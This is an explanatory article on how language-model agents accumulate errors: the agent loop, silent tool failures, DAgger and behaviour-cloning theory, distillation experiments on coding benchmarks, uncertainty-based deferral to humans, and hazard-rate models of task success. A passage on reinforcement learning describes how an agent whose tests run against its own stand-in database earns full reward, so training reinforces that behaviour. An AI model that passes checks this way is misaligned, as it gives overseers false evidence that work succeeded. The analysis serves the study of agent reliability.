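# Self-induced distribution shift and compounding errors in language-model agents, and the signals that predict failure

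## What an agent run is and how an agent changes its own inputs

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out some of what the model writes. The model itself only takes in and produces text, but the software can run a line of its output as a computer command or a database query, or send it as a message to a customer. The result comes back to the model as more text, and the model writes again. Programmers use agents to fix bugs, and companies use them for customer service and research.

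Each action an agent takes changes what it reads next, so a mistake affects later steps too. An agent that makes a bad edit early on may spend the rest of the job working around it. Researchers want to know how such mistakes accumulate, and whether they can measure anything about an agent that predicts failure early enough to intervene.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The software first sends the model a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a note on the working directory and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as list the files in a folder. The software runs the requested command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the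 model again. One user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

At first, each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so the model's input at step 20 still includes everything it wrote at step 4, including any mistakes. Once the text passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version of the history, and the model works from that version from then on.

A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. A prefix is the part of the run that has happened so far, which is all that anyone watching live can use. The context is the text the model reads at a given step. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates the agent proper (the model and the way it is prompted) from the harness, the software that runs the tools and manages the context. Most authors use "agent" for both.

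In symbols, which Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, set out neatly, a task $x$ starts the run, the agent takes actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and the environment returns observations $o_1, o_2, \dots$. The agent draws each action from its policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible next actions given everything so far:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

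At the end, a checker marks the run 1 for success or 0 for failure. For a coding task, the checker is typically a set of tests.

### Three things called "state"

Nearly every paper on agents uses the word "state", and the word can mean at least three things.

"State" can mean the actual environment, including the files on the disk, the rows in the database and what the user actually wants. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* says explicitly that agents never observe this directly. "State" can also mean the context, as Li, Qiang and colleagues define it. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) combines both in a single variable, made up of an interaction log that the agent can read in full and a database that it can reach only through tools. Readers comparing two papers have to check which meaning each one uses.

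The theory of decisions under hidden information represents what an agent takes to be true as a belief state. *Belief Memory* (2026) defines this in the standard way, as a probability distribution over the hidden states given the observations so far. A language model does not store such a distribution, so it has to work out what is true of the database from the context again at each step.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's beliefs in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text. The researchers appended yes-or-no questions to the agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box. They took the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer, then subtracted the same gap when the model saw the question without any history. They applied this measure to 100 cases in which an agent had ignored something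 it had just read. Before the relevant action, the measure favoured neither answer. Right after the action, but before the agent saw the result, it strongly favoured the wrong answer. Seeing the result shifted it back only slightly, and on average it still favoured the wrong answer. When the researchers added a correct description of the environment to the context, success on these cases rose markedly. Because they had selected cases in which the agent ignored an observation, the experiment doesn't measure how common the problem is, but it does show that a belief formed by acting can persist after the agent reads evidence against it.

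Belief divergence is the name for a mismatch between what the agent takes to be true of its environment and what is true.

### A migration that fails silently

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has to add support for several currencies to an online shop. At step 4, it runs a database migration, a script that changes the database's structure, to add a "currency" column to the orders table. The connection drops halfway and the database undoes the change, but a badly written error handler suppresses the error and the script prints "Migration complete". The agent reads this and spends the next 30 steps writing code that fills and reads the new column, rebuilding the invoice page and adding tests. The tests pass because they run against a stand-in database that the agent wrote, which includes the column.

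After step 4, the three kinds of state no longer match. The real database has no such column. The context contains the words "Migration complete", which accurately record what the script printed. The agent believes the column exists, which is reasonable given its context. The agents studied by Wang and colleagues already had the correct information and failed to use it, whereas this agent would have to check the database to get it. By step 34, the context contains many repetitions of the false claim that the column exists, mostly in the agent's own words.

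*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) distinguishes signalled failures, where the tool reports that the call failed, from unsignalled ones, where the status looks like success but the content is unusable. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how much the signal matters by running six models through 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks. In four of the five conditions, the study tampered with a tool once during the run. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent.

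Even the lower figure overstates how well agents detect faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had injected nothing, though these environments do produce some genuine errors. Adding a line to the prompt asking the agent to check each result made no measurable difference. The models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best of late 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models. In Kraishan's silent fault, the shop's database is wrong but the report looks fine, whereas in the migration the environment was right and the report was wrong. It is hard for the agent to tell these two cases apart.

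### The states a policy brings about

A policy chooses actions, and the actions help determine what the policy sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when policy $\pi$ has chosen every action before it. To picture it, run the same policy many times, freeze every run at step $t$, and count how often each situation turns up. Averaging over a run of $T$ steps gives the distribution of states that the policy induces:

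$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t$$

The total cost of a policy is then $T$ times its average cost per step, with the average taken over $d_\pi$. The total therefore depends on how well the policy does in the situations its own actions lead to.

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert, has this problem. Usually, the policy is trained to match the expert's choices in recorded runs, which makes its average error small over the expert's state distribution, $d_{\pi^*}$. Once the policy acts on its own, its states come from its own distribution. One of Ross and colleagues' test problems was steering a car in a racing game. A skilled driver rarely leaves the road, so recordings of skilled driving contain few examples of getting back onto it.

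As an invented example, suppose the copy errs on 2% of steps while it is somewhere the expert would also have been. Suppose also, pessimistically, that any error takes it somewhere the expert never went, with no way back. After 30 steps, $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45%, of runs will have gone somewhere the expert never went, but a test on the expert's recordings would still show an error rate of 2%. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already shown that the resulting bound on extra loss grows with the square of the run's length.

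Language-model agents have the same problem, and their own output adds to it. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* that the context includes the agent's own earlier words, so an agent can drift away from its training data even while the files and databases around it stay as an expert would have left them. They embedded runs of coding agents as vectors and found that the mismatch between a student model and its expert grew as the run went on. In one of their examples, the student failed for 29 turns to locate a bug. A stronger model then took over with the same history, found the bug and fixed it, so the student's earlier turns had evidently not made the task unrecoverable.

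Self-induced distribution shift is a change in the situations an agent meets that its own earlier actions have caused. How unfamiliar those situations are depends on the agent's training. Training an agent to copy a teacher's runs covers only the states the teacher reached. Reinforcement learning on the agent's own runs also covers the states the agent reaches, but Li, Qiang and colleagues note that it usually gives only one pass-or-fail signal for an entire run. The migration is an awkward case under either method because the agent's action at step 4 changed everything that followed, yet the text it reads at step 5 looks just like the text after a successful migration.

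A related term, auto-induced distributional shift, comes from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The paper is about systems that have an incentive to change their users or inputs, such as a recommender that scores better once hard-to-predict users have left. The agent with the failed migration, by contrast, gains nothing from changing its inputs.

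### Uncertainty, and two ways to grade it

An agent's uncertainty might signal that it is failing. Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, and more information reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains no matter how much one knows, as with the roll of a fair die. Uncertainty about whether the currency column exists is epistemic, because a single query would settle it.

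The common measures of uncertainty do not make this distinction. They include the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, the entropy (roughly, the spread) of its probabilities over the words it might have written, and a confidence score that the model states when asked. Oh and colleagues list as an open problem that high uncertainty at a step may reflect ignorance of the right action, or may only mean that several actions would do equally well. For example, an agent choosing between two sensible names for a function splits its probability between them and looks uncertain, even though either name would work.

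An agent's confidence scores are well calibrated when the probabilities it states match the observed frequencies. If an agent gives ten runs an 80% chance of success each and eight succeed, it is well calibrated on those runs. If only five succeed, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well a predictor ranks runs by risk. It is the probability that the predictor gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two failed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one failed and one successful run. The failed run scoring 0.9 ranks above all three successful runs, and the one scoring 0.4 ranks above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and random scoring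 gives 0.5 on average.

Dividing all five scores by ten would not change the AUROC but would ruin the calibration. A predictor that gives every run a risk of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on this set, where two runs in five fail, but its AUROC is 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the AUROC also depends on whether the pairs come from the same task or from different ones.

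### When to ask for help

Deference means stopping to ask a person or a stronger system instead of continuing alone. Tying it to uncertainty is mainly a way to limit both the damage from failures and the time people spend supervising. Agents book flights and modify databases, and some of their actions are hard to reverse. They also fail often. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. A person who approves every step loses most of the benefit of having an agent, and one who checks only at the end finds out about the missing column after 30 wasted steps. Oh and colleagues sketch a compromise for medical agents, which would run unattended while uncertainty is low and call in a clinician when it builds up.

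The compromise works only if uncertainty builds up in the runs that are going wrong. In a pilot study on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, Oh and colleagues averaged each agent's step-by-step uncertainty over the whole run and measured how well this average separated failures from successes. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.69 across two models, two domains and three measures. The study is small, with one attempt per task, and in one of the four settings the model succeeded so often that there were only about four failures to detect. Still, in the telecom domain, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that no measure had a mean AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point of web-research agents' runs.

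The migration suggests how this could happen. From step 5 on, the agent writes ordinary code for a column that its context describes as present, and there is no particular reason for any single step to look doubtful. Does uncertainty at each step rise as errors accumulate, and if not, which other signal does?

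## Compounding errors in imitation learning and training on the agent's own states

Whether a signal can detect accumulating errors depends partly on how fast they accumulate. The oldest answer is Ross and Bagnell's worst-case quadratic bound. If a policy errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps in the states its expert visits, then over $T$ steps on its own it can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes on average.

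### Where the square comes from

Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and a mistake is any other action by the imitator. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance of a mistake at step $t$, measured on the expert's runs, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps.

Until its first mistake, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still somewhere the expert goes. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that, the error rate measured on the expert's runs no longer applies, and the argument assumes the worst, which is that every remaining step is wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$ mistakes, which is never more than $T$. Adding over all the steps at which it could happen gives

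$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon$$

In a longer run, the agent has more chances to make a mistake, and a mistake can affect more later steps. Each of these effects contributes one factor of $T$.

Take $T = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If errors stay isolated, the imitator makes 0.5 mistakes per run on average. If instead the first error makes every later step wrong, step $t$ is right only when all of the first $t$ steps went right, and the average is

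$$\sum_{t=1}^{50}\left(1-0.99^t\right) = 50 - 99\left(1-0.99^{50}\right) \approx 10.9$$

Doubling the run to 100 steps doubles the isolated errors to 1, but it raises the other figure to about 37.

The bound gives 25 wrong steps for the 50-step run, which differs from the result above because the bound doesn't assume that the risk is spread evenly over the steps. Suppose the imitator gets the first step wrong half the time and makes no mistakes on the expert's states after that. Its average error over the 50 steps is still 0.01, but half its runs are wrong at every step, so it averages 25 wrong steps per run. A coding agent that misunderstands the request half the time and then works flawlessly on the wrong problem would fail this way, and its average error per step would still look very low.

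Some chance of recovery does not remove the quadratic growth either. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is $\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$. The same formula gives the expected number of wrong copies when a bit is copied down a chain, where one slip makes every later copy wrong until a second slip flips the bit back. With $T = 50$ steps and a slip rate of $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the expected number of mistakes is 9.4.

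### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy for compounding errors, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's choice of action in the states the learner itself reaches.

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on those runs.
2. Let the policy act on its own, and save every state it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states. The answers serve only as labels, since the policy's own actions have already determined where the run went.
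4. Add the labelled states to everything collected so far, train a new policy on the whole set, and go back to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can choose the actions in a random share of steps, because a poor first policy may otherwise fill the dataset with states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues found that letting the learned policy choose every action after the first round often worked best.

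In the racing-game experiment, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, to the training data. A policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it was trained on. DAgger's policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

The gap in the expert's data is easier to see in their other game, Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so its data had no examples of what to do right up against one. An imitator that ended up there often stayed stuck. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to jump.

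### Recoverability

DAgger measures the learner's error rate on the states the learner itself visits, but the effect of those errors also depends on how much each one adds to the total cost. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states it visits, its total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon$.

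This follows from comparing runs in which the learner takes the first $k$ steps and the expert takes the rest, with $k$ going from $0$ (all expert) to $T$ (all learner). Each increase of $k$ by one gives the learner one step that the expert would have taken. That can raise the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ changes gives a total increase of at most $uT\varepsilon$.

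If the expert can repair any mistake in two steps, $u$ is 2, and the bound for the 50-step example is 1. If some mistakes cannot be repaired, $u$ can be as large as 50, and the bound is again 25. The bound is linear in $T$ only when the number of steps needed for a repair does not grow with $T$. Later authors call $u$ the recoverability parameter and write it as $\mu$.

In the migration example, the agent could recover from the mistake at step 4. One query at step 5 would reveal the missing column, and the agent could run the script again. It could not undo an email to the wrong customer or restore a deleted table that had no backup.

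The parameter $u$ describes how well the expert recovers, but the agent still has to learn to recover. The expert's labels can teach this only if the teacher notices that something is wrong. A teacher model that reads a false "Migration complete" in the student's context may carry on and supply 30 labels that all build on a column that does not exist.

### Log loss and the missing horizon

For over a decade, researchers usually took these results to mean that error grows as $T^2$ when an agent learns by copying recorded runs, but only as $T$ when it can interact with the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of this gap came from the choice of loss function and the way people had analysed it.

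Behaviour cloning is training on recorded expert runs with no further interaction. Foster and colleagues studied it with the log loss, which penalises a policy by $\log(1/p)$ when it gave probability $p$ to the action the expert took. Language models train on the same loss when they learn to predict the next token. If the expert is deterministic and is one of the policies the learner can represent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

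$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The run's length, $T$, does not appear in the bound. $R$ is 1 when a run only passes or fails. If every step can earn a point, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$, which only interactive methods had achieved before.

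The classical argument multiplies the error per step by $T$ to get the chance of at least one mistake in the run, then multiplies by a penalty of up to $T$ for that mistake. Training with log loss removes the first multiplication. A policy's probability for a whole run contains the product of its probabilities for each action, so minimising the summed log loss fits whole runs at once. The chance of any disagreement with the expert during a run then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, whatever the run's length. This chance is the same whether it is measured on the expert's states or the learner's, because their runs coincide until they first disagree. The second multiplication disappears when the penalty for a run with a mistake is 1 instead of $T$.

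Ross and Bagnell's theorem still holds because it takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues show how far training can reduce the errors. If the remaining errors are spread evenly across steps, the error rate per step must fall as the recorded runs get longer. They also prove that no interactive method can improve on their bound in general without further assumptions about the policies.

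Experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly support this. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow with longer runs in a simulated walking task or the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a task where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to the expert's policy, which must be more complex to get longer sequences right. They also expect interaction to help on particular problems, and they construct one where the expert's first move is too complex to copy but a bad first move is easy to correct.

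### What brings the horizon back

The condition that the learner can represent the expert is the weak point. When it fails, the learner's class of policies is misspecified. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measured the difference between two policies' runs by squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when both policies give each run the same probability. They found problems with runs of $T$ steps in which the best policy available to the learner is at distance $d$ from the expert, but training with log loss picks one at a distance of order $Td$, up to the maximum possible distance. With $d = 0.001$ and 100 steps, that is of order 0.1.

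Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that sums a loss over steps suffers at least this linear growth on some problem, and their proof also covers some interactive methods. Comparing the probabilities of whole runs avoids the growth but generally takes too much computation to be practical. The problem used to prove the lower bound is extreme, however, because its mismatch between expert and learner is exponentially small in $T$. The result therefore rules out a general guarantee but does not establish how a real learner would perform.

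Training on the student's own outputs beats copying the teacher even when the two share an architecture, so a poor fit between them cannot be the whole explanation. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that the teacher is noisy. In their model, the recorded expert acts as the true expert does with probability $1-\eta$ and takes a random bad action otherwise, and the learner must match the true expert. The number of recorded runs needed for learning then grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps in a run. At 10% noise and 50 steps, only about one recorded run in 194 contains no noise. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in states it reaches itself, the number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with $T$.

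Sriraman and colleagues compared training on the student's own outputs with copying the teacher. They used two tasks, adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and solving school mathematics problems, and in the second they made the teacher noisy by raising its sampling temperature. Training on the student's own outputs worked clearly better than copying when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when the teacher was clean.

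An expert may also have information that the learner lacks. Robotics researchers often train an expert in a simulator with access to the full hidden state, then train a policy that sees only camera images to copy it. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, bound the resulting misspecification by summing, over the steps, how uncertain the hidden state remains given the observations, so the bound can grow with the length of the run. They also note the approach's known failure to encourage actions whose only purpose is to gather information. An expert that could see the shop's database would never run a query to check it, so an agent that copied this expert would not learn to run one.

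A language-model agent satisfies some of the conditions for the horizon-free bound. It uses the same network at every step, so the class of policies does not have to grow with the length of the run. Its runs are usually scored as pass or fail, so the total reward is bounded, at least if nothing worse than failing the task can happen.

The other conditions look doubtful. A model with 7 billion parameters can hardly represent everything a frontier model does. Teacher models sample their outputs, and they fail many of the tasks they are recorded on. Keeping only the successful runs doesn't remove mistakes that didn't prevent success. The theory also assumes that the agent will face the same distribution of tasks as in the recordings, but programmers use agents on code that nobody recorded. The horizon-free result therefore gives little reason to expect that copying a teacher's runs is enough.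 The rest of the theory doesn't determine how much an agent would gain from training on its own states, so this has to be measured in experiments.

### Experiments with coding agents

Lauffer and colleagues adapted DAgger into a method they call on-policy expert corrections. The student model starts a coding task, and at a random turn between 0 and 30 a stronger expert model takes over and finishes it. They kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's turns. Ordinary DAgger asks the expert for one action at a time, so it has no finished run to test.

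Their larger student was a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, already trained on 2,000 runs by its expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to check fixes for 500 real software issues. It solved 31.2% at the start. Training on another 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, while training on a mixture of 2,000 complete runs and 961 corrections raised it to 40.0%. A 7-billion-parameter student trained with corrections reached 20.8%. A similar model trained on complete runs had a published score of 15.2%, but it had less training data (5,016 runs against 8,943).

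Two details weaken the result. The main published competitor at 32 billion parameters scored 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues ran it, but its developers had reported 40.2%. The result also depended on removing the few correction runs, fewer than 4%, that contained long repetitive stretches, such as 20 file-reading commands in a row. Leaving them in cut the score from 40.0% to 36.4%, about as much as the corrections had gained over complete expert runs.

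In *Revisiting DAgger*, Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher's probability of being chosen falls as training goes on. The teacher labels every turn, regardless of who acted. In a simpler variant, the student acts up to a random turn and the teacher acts from then on, much as in Lauffer and colleagues' method. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. Li and colleagues trained the students on up to 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of software issues with tests, and tested them on 100 held-out SWE-Gym tasks and the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would run on their system.

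| Training method | 4B, Verified | 8B, Verified | 4B, held-out | 8B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% | 5% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% | 8% | 4% |
| Copying successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% | 15% | 12% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% | 16% | 16% |
| Student first, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% | 16% | 17% |
| DAgger with turn-by-turn mixing | 27.3% | 29.8% | 17% | 19% |

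On-policy distillation, the strongest baseline, also trains on the student's own states. The student produces the whole run, and the teacher scores every token in it.

### Does the shift matter in practice?

On SWE-bench Verified, turn-by-turn DAgger beat copying by 4.4 and 6.4 points, and the 32-billion-parameter student with corrections beat it by 4 points. Four points is about 20 tasks. If one treats two scores as independent samples, the standard error of their difference is about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs. No single comparison is strong evidence, but two groups using different models and teachers found gains at every model size they tried.

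These methods also change which data the student sees and how varied they are, so a better score could have causes other than a smaller distribution shift. Li and colleagues examined the shift more directly by measuring the KL divergence between the token probabilities of the 4-billion-parameter student and those of its teacher on the student's own runs. Under plain copying, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This pattern would be expected if copying had improved the student on the teacher's states but made it worse on its own, though ordinary overfitting could produce a similar curve.

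Lauffer and colleagues' results give weaker support to the mechanism. If unfamiliar states accumulate over a run, students should learn more from corrections that begin late than from corrections that begin early. Students trained on takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the tasks. These rates rise in the predicted order, but the highest and lowest differ by only eight tasks. The corrections also did not visibly reduce looping. Among failed runs that never submitted a fix, a judge model classed 53.7% of the corrected student's runs as stuck in a loop, compared with 50.0% after training on complete expert runs alone.

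*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (Zhao and Yu, 2026) most directly challenges the common view that drift causes the failures that remain after on-policy distillation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes a version of this view in which accumulating tool errors can make the teacher's feedback on later steps less reliable. Zhao and Yu reasoned that if drift carries the student beyond the teacher's competence, the teacher should also fail when it acts from the student's worst states. They selected the turns, from the fifth onwards, where a 4-billion-parameter student disagreed most with its 9-billion-parameter teacher, and had the teacher take over from each one eight times.

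In ALFWorld's household tasks, the teacher succeeded in 44.2% of takeovers, while the student succeeded 39.9% of the time from the same states. The teacher's and student's success rates were 10.2% and 6.1% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and 27.5% and 18.6% in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments. The teacher succeeded from 14.4% to 51.7% of the states from which the student went on to fail, depending on the environment.

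Zhao and Yu's results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the student has not drifted beyond what the teacher can handle, because a rescue needs only one success and most takeovers still failed. The teacher solved 63.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 33.5% of WebShop tasks when it started from the beginning, well above its success rate after taking over. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and a late takeover leaves fewer turns, but it fits the idea that the student's earlier steps had reduced the teacher's chance of success.

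Zhao and Yu make a better case for a second cause. A teacher that scores one token at a time doesn't penalize one more look or one more search. A student trained on those scores kept repeating such actions until it ran out of turns in about a third of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld episodes and over half of WebShop ones. They retrained the teacher to score the student's words as it would when shown a successful takeover. With the retrained teacher, the 4-billion-parameter student's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 65.8% to 81.9%. Three methods designed to keep the student near states the teacher would normally visit scored between 58.4% and 61.6%, below plain on-policy distillation.

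The evidence suggests that when small students learn by copying a larger model, the shift lowers their performance by a few percentage points, far less than the quadratic worst case. Once students train on their own states, the quality of the teacher's feedback can matter more than further efforts to keep them close to the teacher. All of these students are far less capable than the frontier models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is still unknown.

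### Reinforcement learning on the agent's own runs

Reinforcement learning also trains the agent on its own states, and it needs no teacher. In Li and colleagues' comparison it barely helped, adding 0.4 and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. They used GRPO, which samples several attempts at each task and reinforces the actions taken in the better ones. If every attempt fails, there is no better attempt to reinforce. The untrained 8-billion-parameter student succeeded in 2% of attempts on held-out tasks, and at that rate an agent would fail all of eight attempts about 85% of the time.

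The comparison is also uneven because the reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks, which its developers had chosen for moderate difficulty. It shows that a weak agent may need a teacher to get started, but it provides little evidence about agents that already succeed often.

Lauffer and colleagues tried something in between, training students on their own successful runs. The smaller student's performance barely changed, and the larger student's got much worse. Successful runs can contain bad habits, since an agent can go through a long repetitive loop and still complete an easy task, and this form of training teaches the student to copy every step. It also ignores failed runs, whereas full reinforcement learning can make the actions in them less likely.

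Zhao and Yu point out that reinforcement learning has an advantage over imitation because it learns from failures. A run that ends without finishing the task gets zero reward, however reasonable each step looked, so training penalises delays that a teacher's scores don't. But the reward depends entirely on the final checker. If the checker runs the shop's tests against the agent's own stand-in database, the run with the failed migration gets full reward, and training makes that behaviour more likely.

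## Whether the chance of an error stays constant over a run

The quadratic bound describes a worst case, in which one mistake ruins every later step. Forecasts of how far agents can get usually start from a simpler assumption, that the chance of failure is the same at every step. How far real agents depart from this assumption, and in which direction, affects when to supervise them. Most of the supervision should come early if the risk falls as a run goes on, but a long run needs more attention towards its end if mistakes lead to further mistakes.

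### The constant-rate formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the run. It then completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. Its horizon $H_s$ is the length of task it completes with probability $s$. Setting $p^{H_s} = s$ and taking logarithms gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For an even chance of success ($s = 0.5$), an agent that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a horizon of 693. When $p$ is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

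Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the two assumptions behind this formula. The chance of getting a step right is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and the agent never corrects a mistake. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, where one of the slides had the title "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the text so far.)

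The formula supports that conclusion only if $p$ stops improving, and Sinha and colleagues use it to argue the opposite. Raising the horizon from 64 steps to 128 and then 256 requires raising accuracy per step from 98.92% to 99.46% and then 99.73%. Each doubling takes a smaller gain than the last, so progress that seems to be levelling off on short tests can still be exponential on long tasks.

Neither assumption is safe for agents, because an agent's earlier actions affect its later steps and it can repair some of its mistakes, for instance by fixing a bug after a test fails. The formula might still be a decent approximation, and for a while it seemed to be.

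### Half-lives for agents

METR, a research non-profit, gives agents software tasks and measures how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate. The philosopher Toby Ord applied the constant-rate model to these results in an essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025).

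Ord measured task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If the chance of failing is the same in each minute, the 50% horizon $T$ is a half-life, and the agent completes a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/T}$. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour ones. Under this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. METR had found that horizons were doubling every seven months, so Ord estimated that agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

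The model is based on the idea that a longer task contains more subtasks, and that failing any of them fails the whole task. Ord took the model's reasonable fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Some of the results already differed slightly from what a constant error rate predicts. METR's estimated time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, where a constant rate predicts a third. Ord put this within the margin of error. The human results were harder to reconcile with a constant rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time.

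### Ord's change of mind

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. This is the standard next step up in survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. It adds one parameter, $k$:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

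With $k = 1$, this is Ord's original model. The hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far, falls as $t$ grows if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1.

Adding a parameter nearly always improves a statistical fit, so a better fit alone would have been weak evidence. Ord was persuaded because the estimate of $k$ was significantly below 1 for every AI model in the data. The estimates clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what the formula implies for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

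| Task length | Constant rate ($k=1$) | Agents ($k=0.6$) | Humans ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower $k$ therefore means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. The loss is greatest when people want near-certain success. Under a constant error rate, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 99% of tasks lasting up to 104 seconds, but with $k = 0.6$ it would do so only for tasks lasting up to about six seconds.

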